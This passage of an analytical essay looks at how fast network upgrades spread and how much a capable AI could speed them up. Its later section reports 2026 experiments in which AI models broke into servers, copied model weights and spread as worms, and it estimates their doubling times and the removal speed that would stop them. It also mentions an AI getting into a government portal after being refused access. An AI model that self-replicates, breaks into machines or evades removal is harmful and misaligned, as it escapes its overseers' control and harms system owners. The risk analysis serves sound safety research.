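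In November 1981 the network researcher Jon Postel published a plan to complete the transition from NCP to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. Computers that supported both protocols would relay mail and other traffic in the meantime. During 1982 the network's managers blocked NCP for a day, and later for two days, to show the remaining NCP users what would happen if they were not ready. The managers then turned NCP off as planned, although some sites needed a few more months to finish switching.

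This flag day worked because the ARPANET had only a few hundred computers and a single funder. Its managers could also enforce the deadline because they controlled the machines that carried everyone's packets, a power nobody has over today's internet. Even under these conditions, the change took more than a year from the plan's publication.

### What predicts speed?

The table compares these changes, along with the slower upgrade of Cloudflare customers' servers. The starting dates are when each change became widely available or when its plan was published, so they leave out earlier development.

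| Change | Start | Progress | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty file | 19 July 2024 | 8.5 million machines within 78 minutes | One company |
| WhatsApp's encryption | November 2014 | More than a billion users in 17 months | One company |
| Post-quantum key exchange | March 2024 | Half of human traffic to Cloudflare in 19 months | About half a dozen browser makers and large hosts |
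| HTTPS with free certificates | December 2015 | Under 40% to 58% of Firefox page loads in 19 months | Two authorities at first, then many hosting companies and site owners |
| ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP | November 1981 | Nearly all computers in about 14 months, with some finishing later | One sponsor and the operators of a few hundred computers |
| Post-quantum support on customers' own servers | September 2023 | 12.8% in three years | Thousands of separate operators |

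The number of decision makers seems to matter a lot. The two post-quantum rows involve the same encryption and the same company, but browsers, which have only a few makers, are far ahead of servers, which have thousands of operators. Automatic updates explain some of this gap, because browsers usually update themselves and many servers do not. The two causes are hard to separate, since a company that can update millions of machines automatically also makes the decision for their owners.

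Even with few decision makers and automatic updates, a change could stall if it was incompatible with equipment already in use. Google had both advantages in 2018 but could not turn on post-quantum encryption for everyone, because some existing equipment broke the connections. The ARPANET's managers did not need this compatibility because they could disconnect anyone who failed to upgrade.

Private benefit matters most when many owners have to act. Website owners adopted HTTPS in their own interest once it was free and browsers warned visitors about sites without it. By contrast, Google needed only its own reason to give Chrome users post-quantum encryption, which most of them have probably never heard of.

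The fast changes described here all reached their targets, so they are not evidence of how often changes with the same advantages fail. But they do show that the internet's size alone does not make change slow. A CrowdStrike update reached millions of machines in just over an hour, while a few thousand server operators can take years to install an available update.

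## How much of the delay could a highly capable AI remove?

OpenSSL already contains the post-quantum code that many of those server operators have yet to install, so an AI that wrote code faster would not have helped them. A highly capable AI could remove most of the delay from some parts of an upgrade and hardly any from others, so the total time saved depends on how long each part takes.

### The stages of an upgrade

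A network upgrade usually goes through seven stages: design, agreement on a standard, coding, testing, purchase, installation and the retirement of old equipment. Design and coding consist almost entirely of thought and labour. When servers rejected TLS 1.3's version number, for example, an AI might have thought of a solution sooner than David Benjamin did.

An AI could draft a standard in minutes and answer every objection on the mailing list, but the other participants would still have to read the draft and agree to it. A company whose products the standard would break would have a reason to object.

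Testing takes both labour and waiting. An AI can write test programs quickly, but some faults, like those that broke TLS 1.3, appear only on equipment that the developers do not own. Other evidence takes years to build up. Researchers did not break SIKE until 2022, years after Google and Cloudflare had tried it on live traffic. AI could shorten that type of wait, because searching for attacks on an encryption method is mostly intellectual work.

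Buying an upgrade requires money and someone's approval. Installing it may be as simple as an automatic download, or it may require a technician's visit. Retiring the old technology depends on the last party to switch, since a provider cannot turn off IPv4 while its customers still visit sites that need it.

The table divides a hypothetical ten-year upgrade into these stages. The lengths are only illustrative, and real upgrades vary enormously.

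| Stage | Years | Of which thinking and coding | What takes up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 1 | – |
| Agreement on a standard | 2 | 0 | Consent |
| Coding | 2 | 2 | – |
| Testing | 1.5 | 1 | Waiting for evidence |
| Purchase | 1 | 0 | Money and approval |
| Installation | 1.5 | 0 | Physical work |
| Retirement of old equipment | 1 | 0 | Money and consent |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 6 years |

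### What Amdahl's law implies

Engineers use Amdahl's law to estimate how much a computer gains from extra processors. It describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a process takes T years and a share p of it becomes k times faster, the new time is

T × (1 − p) + T × p / k

In the example, T is 10 years and p is 0.4. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the upgrade takes 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 / 100, or 6.04 years, which is only 1.66 times faster overall. Making the AI another ten times faster would save about 13 more days, while shortening the other six years by a tenth would save about seven months.

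An AI would therefore save more time if it could also change what operators decide or pay for. In the example, getting consent and money takes four of the remaining six years, and physical work and waiting for evidence take the other two.

| What the AI does | Thinking and coding | Consent and money | Physical work and waiting | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Thinks and codes 100 times faster | 0.04 | 4 | 2 | 6.04 |
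| Also persuades operators, halving the time for consent and money | 0.04 | 2 | 2 | 4.04 |
| Pays operators or directs them by law, cutting that time to a tenth | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Also pays for enough installers and trials to halve the rest | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.44 |

The last two rows are generous. IPv6 spread only gradually in China despite government pressure, and the ARPANET's managers needed more than a year to switch protocols even though they could disconnect anyone who ignored them. An AI would also have to obtain the money or the legal authority.

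For IPv6, the labour share was probably much smaller than 40%. If design and coding took five of the 32 years since the IETF chose it, an AI that did both instantly would have left 27 years of delay.

Amdahl's law is too pessimistic here because it treats the slow stages as fixed, when a good design can shorten them. Disguising TLS 1.3 as an earlier version, for example, avoided a long wait for owners to replace their middleboxes. A better designer would find more such tricks, or would notice that an overlay could make a replacement unnecessary. But designers can do little about some obstacles, such as the incompatibility of IPv4 with any address longer than 32 bits.

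The law can also overestimate the time saved, because it assumes that the stages follow one another, when in practice they overlap. Chrome and Firefox were testing drafts of TLS 1.3 while the working group was still revising the standard. If programmers finish their code while waiting for agreement, writing it faster does not shorten the total delay.

### How much of the labour can AI already do?

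Formal verification gives some of the clearest evidence. It means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has some property for every permitted input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Verification used to be very laborious. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They converted existing fuzz tests into proofs. Fuzz tests feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

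According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. They establish that the program will not crash or misuse memory under those conditions, but a library could still give the wrong answer. This is narrower than a proof that all 123 libraries are secure.

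Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering a whole x86 program running under Linux. Zellic and V12, both security companies, used frontier models guided by human experts, so the method still depended on some scarce labour.

Upgrades also often require translating a large body of code from one language to another. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a verified translation of 1,276 statements between two languages for writing proofs. AI models translated 97% of them without help. People then solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken three person-months by hand, so by that estimate human labour fell by a factor of about 30. The statements came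 from a textbook, so they were tidier than a telephone company's code.

Testing now takes less expert time too. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model a goal and no instructions on how to reach it. The model built a complete fuzzing lab for a heavily reviewed software library in less than a day, which the firm estimates would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks.

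The savings may be larger on very big tasks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year project in 2024 to do the same thing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude also rewrote more than 30 biology models in under four weeks to make them run about four times faster on average.

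These figures measure different things, and companies that sell AI or AI-assisted security published most of them. But the choice of figure changes the result only slightly. The ten-year upgrade takes 6.4 years if AI makes thinking and coding 10 times faster, 6.13 years if 30 times, and 6.04 years if 100 times.

A more important question is whether these tasks resemble the work of upgrading a network. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt within the computer, so an AI can try again immediately. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and they think that deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. With a protocol, the hard part is specifying how other people's equipment behaves. A proof that Chrome followed the TLS 1.3 standard would not have revealed that some Canon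 printers used extension number 40 for something else.

Finished work can also accumulate faster than people can act on it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an Anthropic model found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, and that those projects had 97 fixes by 22 May 2026. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the risk that nobody adopts verified code as a separate obstacle from the cost of producing it.

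### What do operators let AI change?

Telecom operators are already deciding how much control to give AI, which makes them a useful test of the consent stages. TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5. At Level 4, software monitors the network, diagnoses problems, chooses a response and carries it out, though people still help set the goals (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). A Level 4 rating applies to one job in one part of a network, such as repairing faults in the radio equipment.

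The Australian operator NBN Co received such a rating in June 2026 for a system it runs with the equipment maker Ericsson. In some weather, the atmosphere bends radio signals, which degrades wireless broadband. The system's AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause, applies a fix and reverses it if necessary. The standard procedure doesn't require a person to approve each step.

Few operators have gone that far across their whole business. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 survey with TM Forum, found that 6% of operators rated themselves at Level 4 and 22% expected to be there within three years. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an association of mobile operators, places most operators at Level 2 or 3, where people at least approve the decisions. Telecoms Tech News reports that none of 50 operators followed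 by the research firm TeckNexus had removed human review of exceptions.

Some parts of the industry are moving faster. More operators reached Level 4 in particular domains from the second half of 2025, a significant change according to a TM Forum report quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. However, the share of operators at Level 3 or above overall rose only from 19% to 21% in a year. Okeleke (2026), in *Agentic AI in telecoms*, finds that most operators are still piloting AI agents.

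Better models alone might not shorten the delay much. The NGMN Alliance expects large-scale adoption to depend more on common standards, audit records, secure identities for agents and other supporting systems than on what any one model can do. According to IBM, many parts of a network stop at Level 3 because the extra return from going further doesn't justify dealing with missing data or regulation. An executive at the French operator Orange told IBM, "It doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere."

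Operators also need time to trust an AI before they let it act on its own. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) describes Orange's plan for AI to earn trust at each step as it moves from assisting people to recommending actions to acting within set limits. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much freedom operators can safely give an agent if they cannot prove what it did or why. Pearce cites a recent case in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after being refused access.

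Cloud companies may be further along because each controls its own network from end to end. TM Forum describes a workshop where Google Cloud demonstrated methods for running global networks at Levels 4 to 5 with very little human intervention.

This kind of automation could shorten installation in a real upgrade. Operators would be less afraid to make changes such as filtering false routes if a system could apply the change, watch for trouble and undo it. Automation could also shorten purchase. According to IBM, the Brazilian operator Telefónica Vivo cut budget approval time by 60% by automating the planning of its transmission network. If budget approval took up the whole year of purchase in the example, the same cut would save about seven months.

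Field repairs still need people, though. In the NGMN Alliance's description of a future Level 4 network, engineers travel to the site with an AI assistant. Automating one network also doesn't give other networks a reason to upgrade, and it can even prolong the use of old technology. The Canadian operator TELUS uses an automated system to find and reuse idle IPv4 addresses, which makes it cheaper to delay the move to IPv6.

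### Does adoption have speed limits?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a better language model, from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Each moves at its own pace. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Their argument is close to applying Amdahl's law to the whole economy.

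Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around production lines, and they had to work out how to do this by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

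"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes could cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

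The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe fit the testing stage well, as the trials of TLS 1.3 showed. They also fit purchase and installation, when thousands of operators have to decide. But their essay is mostly about people who must change how they work, and many network changes don't require users to do anything differently. They warn that making software available is different from getting people to use it. When Chrome turned on post-quantum encryption, the update put it into use on millions of computers without anyone having to learn a new habit. The speed limits therefore apply much more to replacements than to control points.

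*The real AI deploys itself* takes the opposing view that friction is largely a shortage of skilled labour. Experts can already overcome much of it, but there are too few of them. "Real AI" would by definition match the best human scientists, and companies could also run it as consultants, salespeople and lobbyists. It could study each business, write a plan for using AI there and offer a free one-month trial. Copies could share what they learned, so later customers would benefit from work with earlier ones. Firms that hesitated would fall behind their competitors.

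A highly capable AI would help somewhat with agreement and purchase. To coordinate an upgrade, the schemes that Avramopoulos and Ye and colleagues proposed need somebody to find out what thousands of operators would accept, and an AI could negotiate with all of them at once. It could also do the paperwork for a small provider that wants to publish RPKI records but has no spare engineer. In the threshold model, this help lowers the cost of adoption, but adoption starts only if the cost falls below what the first adopter gains alone.

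Competitive pressure is weaker here than the essay assumes. A shop that ignores a useful AI system may lose customers to a rival, but a network that ignores BGPsec loses nothing, because its rivals gain nothing by adopting it alone. The essay's example is Uber, which broke local laws to expand quickly and had loyal customers by the time opponents organised. Uber could do that because, like WhatsApp and unlike IPv6, it did not need other companies to install anything.

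The two essays disagree most directly about persuasion. *The real AI deploys itself* expects AI to be extremely persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. They note that participants in persuasion experiments usually stand to lose nothing, or only a small amount such as a £20 bonus. Neither side has data from anything like a network upgrade. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could still persuade operators to filter false routes, which already benefits them, but would struggle to persuade one to pay for BGPsec when others don't. Operators could also have their own AI advisers, and a good one would recommend against a bad deal.

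*The real AI deploys itself* concedes that people could use labour to add friction as well as remove it, for instance by exposing a company that breaks the rules, but predicts that they will start too late. That may be true of a new service, but the friction in the internet's basic protocols is decades old.

### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The calculation above used 100, the top of that range. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

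Amodei applies the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence, asking how much more of it helps when other things are scarce. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise adds little once something else is the limit. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

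The first two fit the stages of testing and installation. Amodei includes communication with people and existing software infrastructure among the things that move at their own speed. The need for data explains why Firefox's developers ran their trial on 160,000 copies of the browser, since they could not have deduced the settings of every firewall, however clever they were. Human constraints cover most of the agreement, purchase and retirement stages. Physical laws hardly matter, because an upgrade that takes operators ten years is far slower than those laws allow.

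He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, by inventing better experiments or improving slow institutions. So the delay in the example might stay close to six years for the first upgrade an AI works on but be much shorter for the fifth. An AI could, for example, build a permanent network of test devices or help operators set up the trusted institution that coordinated upgrades need. Both would take some time and consent to build.

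Faster technology could also leave people with less time for each decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this asymmetric acceleration and compares it to living through a century of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If AI produces ten times as many good protocol designs, the same operators and working groups have to choose among them. Agreement could take longer than it does now, unless they let AI do more of the choosing.

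Amodei also assumes that the AI will respect human constraints. He writes that an aligned AI, one whose aims match people's, would not want to break laws or harm anyone to work faster. An AI without those scruples could break into machines rather than wait for people to agree to changes and make purchases, but its code would still have to run on existing equipment.

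## How fast can AI-driven software spread through the network as it stands?

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer used existing protocols and didn't need owners' consent. It could infect any reachable computer that ran certain Microsoft database software and lacked a fix released about six months earlier. In 2026 three research teams tested how well AI models could spread in a similar way. Their software could get into a wider range of machines than Slammer, but it spread hundreds or thousands of times more slowly.

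### Slammer's growth curve

The Slammer worm sent copies of itself to random internet addresses. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses a second early on. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, so if 75,000 belonged to vulnerable computers, about one attempt in 57,000 would have succeeded. Each infected computer would then have infected another about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected computers would have doubled about every 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

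Growth like this slows down as the worm runs out of machines. If p is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and r is the initial growth rate, then

dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the infected share grows. The last factor is the chance that a vulnerable machine the worm finds is still uninfected. It falls from 99% when p is 1% to 10% when p is 90%, because more of the machines the worm finds are already infected. The solution is a logistic curve, as in the IPv6 projection. In that projection r was 0.26 a year, while for Slammer it was about 0.08 a second, roughly ten million times faster.

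This formula predicts that Slammer, starting from one machine, would have reached 90% of its victims in under three minutes. It took longer because its own traffic filled the links it was using, and some networks shut down under the load. The worm carried no harmful instructions, but the congestion led to cancelled flights and cash machine outages.

The number of machines with the flaw it used, not its speed, determined how far Slammer spread. Code Red, a slower worm from 2001, took about 37 minutes to double its infections but reached more machines than Slammer, more than 359,000, because the flaw it used was more common.

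Slammer was also unusually easy to block. Its packets all looked alike and used a port that few essential services needed, so many networks were filtering them out within an hour. The filtering relieved the congestion but did not limit infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm that fast.

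### How often can an AI model copy itself?

An AI-driven worm must either install the model that directs it on each new machine or stay in contact with a machine that already runs the model. Installing the model means copying its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, to a computer with enough memory. The computer usually also needs a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that can do many calculations at once, to run the model at a useful speed.

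*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published in May by the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested whether models could do all of this without help. The researchers gave AI agents the address of a test server and told them to break in and set up a working model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers had built one simple flaw into the server and left out the intrusion detection and other defences a company would normally have. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied their own weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't access their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

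| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
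| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates leave out attempts where the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%.

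Most failures came after the agent had broken into the server, when it had to find the model's files, transfer them and get the model running on an unfamiliar machine. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 attempts but left a working copy only twice. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64% of attempts and produced a copy in 19%.

Newer models have already surpassed several of these results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) earlier tested seven leading models on the separate components of replication and found that they could not yet do all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 later completed the whole sequence in most of its attempts. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B with less than a quarter as many parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the 81% and 33% figures reflect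 early 2026, not the present limit. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the trajectory the "genuinely new" part.

All of these agents had been instructed to spread. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability to replicate rose.

### How fast do the copies spread?

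Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented server in Canada and spread in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene after that. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. Across the study, a copy typically took 30 to 60 minutes.

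The Canada-to-India chain was a single successful run, and the researchers had arranged in advance for each server to find the next one. In a separate series of tests, the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

A worm that has to find its own targets is slower. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Each machine had a flaw or faulty setting common in company networks. They ran the test 15 times, for seven days each.

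On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, a copy seven steps from the original. Gizmodo reports that it took about five days to infect half the machines. Going from one machine to 16 takes four doublings, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 30 hours, compared with every 8.5 seconds for Slammer. The AI-driven worm was slow mainly because it had to examine each machine to find a way in.

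Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, breaks the worm's performance into three stages. It detected about 80% of flaws, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, for an overall success rate of about 37%. The researchers had given the worm prepared tools for copying itself, which may explain why that stage went so much better than in Palisade's tests.

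The worm installed the model only on the minority of machines with a suitable GPU, and copies on weaker machines sent requests to one of these. This lets a worm use devices far too small to hold a model, but each GPU can process only a limited number of requests at once. An AI can also act on a distant machine without installing a model there. In July 2026, AI agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through existing services.

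### How much does a model's size slow it down?

Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, which makes it about 67 million times larger. There are eight bits in a byte, so on a connection of 100 megabits a second, sending it takes

(27,000 megabytes × 8) / 100 = 2,160 seconds

or 36 minutes. Slammer's packet would take about 32 millionths of a second on the same connection.

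The transfer time depends heavily on where the copies are. It drops to under four minutes between data centres with 1-gigabit-a-second links, and breaking in and installing the software then take most of the time. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would need three hours. The larger Qwen model, at 119 gigabytes, would take more than two and a half hours even at 100 megabits a second. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times but usually reduce the model's quality somewhat. Some copies in Palisade's tests instead downloaded the weights from a public website, which avoids a slow upload, but the company running the site could block the download.

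A model that spreads to a new machine needs hardware that can run it. The smaller Qwen models in Palisade's tests each used one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest used two newer GPUs. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have one, are reachable and can be broken into.

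Anthropic has examined whether cheaper devices could remove this bottleneck. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. They expect the number of copies to double over days rather than minutes, but say there would be no central point from which to shut them down.

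To test the hardware, Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box could hold the model, so each ran one part of it and passed its result to the next.

The cluster of 15 TV boxes worked but produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If planning and installing one new copy took 100,000 tokens, the cluster would need about three days to generate them. It would also have to take control of another 15 boxes to double the number of working models.

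In a separate test, the researchers put a worm on a simulated network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, but it is too large to run on the TV boxes. Models small enough for the boxes could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them, so they cannot yet spread on their own.

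Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. According to 爱范儿, this assumes that small models keep gaining 13.7 points a year on a general index of AI capability. That is a reasonable way to guess when they will match GLM-5.2 overall, but a model with the same score could still be worse at this task.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's researchers had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. He pointed out that their own software launched the AI programs, that they told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Reuters likewise reported in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. Four successes out of five should therefore not be treated as a success rate for real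 devices. Many home devices also sit behind a router that drops unexpected traffic from outside, so the worm would often need another way into the house. But Palisade's agents did have to break into their targets, so that step is not purely hypothetical, even if those targets were easy.

### Why a million copies in 17 hours is an upper bound

If every copy made another copy every 50 minutes, roughly the pace of Palisade's longest chain, one copy would become about a million (2²⁰) after 20 doublings, or about 17 hours. Several things would make the real pace slower.

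The calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds. If one attempt in three succeeds, as with Qwen3.6-27B, the number of copies grows by a third in each round instead of doubling, and reaching a million takes about 40 hours. At the 6% rate that Qwen3.5-122B achieved on the third server, it takes more than eight days. These estimates still assume that the agent always has another easy target.

It also assumes a million suitable machines. If only 20,000 vulnerable servers had the right GPUs, the number of copies could never pass 20,000, and growth would slow well before that as agents kept finding servers that already had a copy. Copies could also spread to weaker machines, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, but those machines would have to share the GPUs on the 20,000 servers. Some vulnerable machines may also be unreachable. For example, a company might keep its most powerful servers on a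 separate network.

Finally, owners can detect and remove copies. A worm shrinks if defenders remove each copy, on average, before it makes a new one. If each copy makes new ones at a steady rate, the worm shrinks when the average copy survives for less than about 1.44 times the doubling time (the doubling time divided by ln 2). The table shows this limit for the worms discussed so far, assuming that defenders also fix the flaw so that cleaned machines stay clean.

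| Worm | Doubling time | Time to a million copies | Average removal time needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 12 hours | 53 minutes |
| Palisade's chain, if every attempt succeeded | 50 minutes | 17 hours | 72 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | About 30 hours | 25 days | 43 hours |
| Consumer-device worm, taking "days" as three | 3 days | 60 days | 4.3 days |

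No human team could have removed Slammer in 12 seconds, but a team watching closely could remove a worm within 43 hours. How closely teams watch varies greatly. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the security company Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. This is longer than every removal time in the table, so even the slowest of these worms could keep growing if defenders took that long to detect it.

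That median includes intruders who were trying to hide, and an AI-driven worm would be hard to miss in some ways. In the last of the 20 doublings, half a million machines would each have to send 27 gigabytes to another machine. Air and colleagues list large transfers and unusual GPU activity among the signs that could reveal a copy. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and the owner of a $55 TV box is unlikely to check for any of these signs. A filter that recognised one copy might also miss the next, because each copy in Palisade's tests had a somewhat different setup. Guan and colleagues deliberately did not design their worm to hide its activity, so their test gives little evidence of how long a stealthier one would last.

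Slow patching would also leave more machines vulnerable to a worm, though the worm would still need time to reach them.

### Does variety among machines still slow spread?

Traditional worms depend on many machines having the same flaw. Slammer could infect only machines running particular Microsoft software, however badly other machines were configured. Guan and colleagues point out that even worms that can exploit several flaws carry a fixed set of exploits, so patching those flaws has been enough to stop them. A network with many kinds of machines therefore had some protection.

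Worms with fixed code could still do enormous damage where many computers ran the same software. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

The 2026 experiments suggest that variety among machines no longer provides the same protection. Guan and colleagues' worm reached 62% of a network with three broad kinds of machine. It was able to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, because it could read about them while running. According to CleverHans, the research group's blog, the worm also exploited ordinary mistakes such as reused passwords. Those can occur on any kind of machine. An expert interviewed by Scientific American considers AI-powered worms especially dangerous because they do not depend on a single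 weakness.

However, the researchers had put a flaw in every machine in that network. The study shows that one worm can adapt to many kinds of vulnerable machine, but not what share of real machines it could enter. Even with these flaws, the worm failed to reach more than a third of the machines in a week.

Variety also slows an adaptive worm. Slammer did the same thing to every computer, so it never had to investigate one. An AI-driven worm has to identify each machine, find a weakness and get its software running there. This extra work and the size of the model account for much of the gap between 8.5 seconds and 30 hours. Faster hardware and better models should narrow the gap, but a worm that reasons about each target will probably remain slower than one that sends the same packet to every machine.

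In Palisade's tests, getting the copy to run was harder than exploiting a different flaw on each server. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the second and third servers in more than 90% of attempts, but produced a working copy in fewer than 10%. 爱范儿 similarly describes setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware as the stage that most tests the AI's intelligence, because it involves a long series of choices and a single mistake can ruin the attempt.

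Small models are already fairly good at parts of this. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from a Jetson Nano, a small single-board computer, to a Mac and a powerful gaming GPU. Getting a model running on a machine an attacker already controls is much easier than breaking into the machine, but the variety of hardware might have been expected to make this step harder.

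Experts consulted for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate was roughly three times as high if the capability to create such worms became widely available. The sample was small and the estimates were very uncertain. The experts also disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most.

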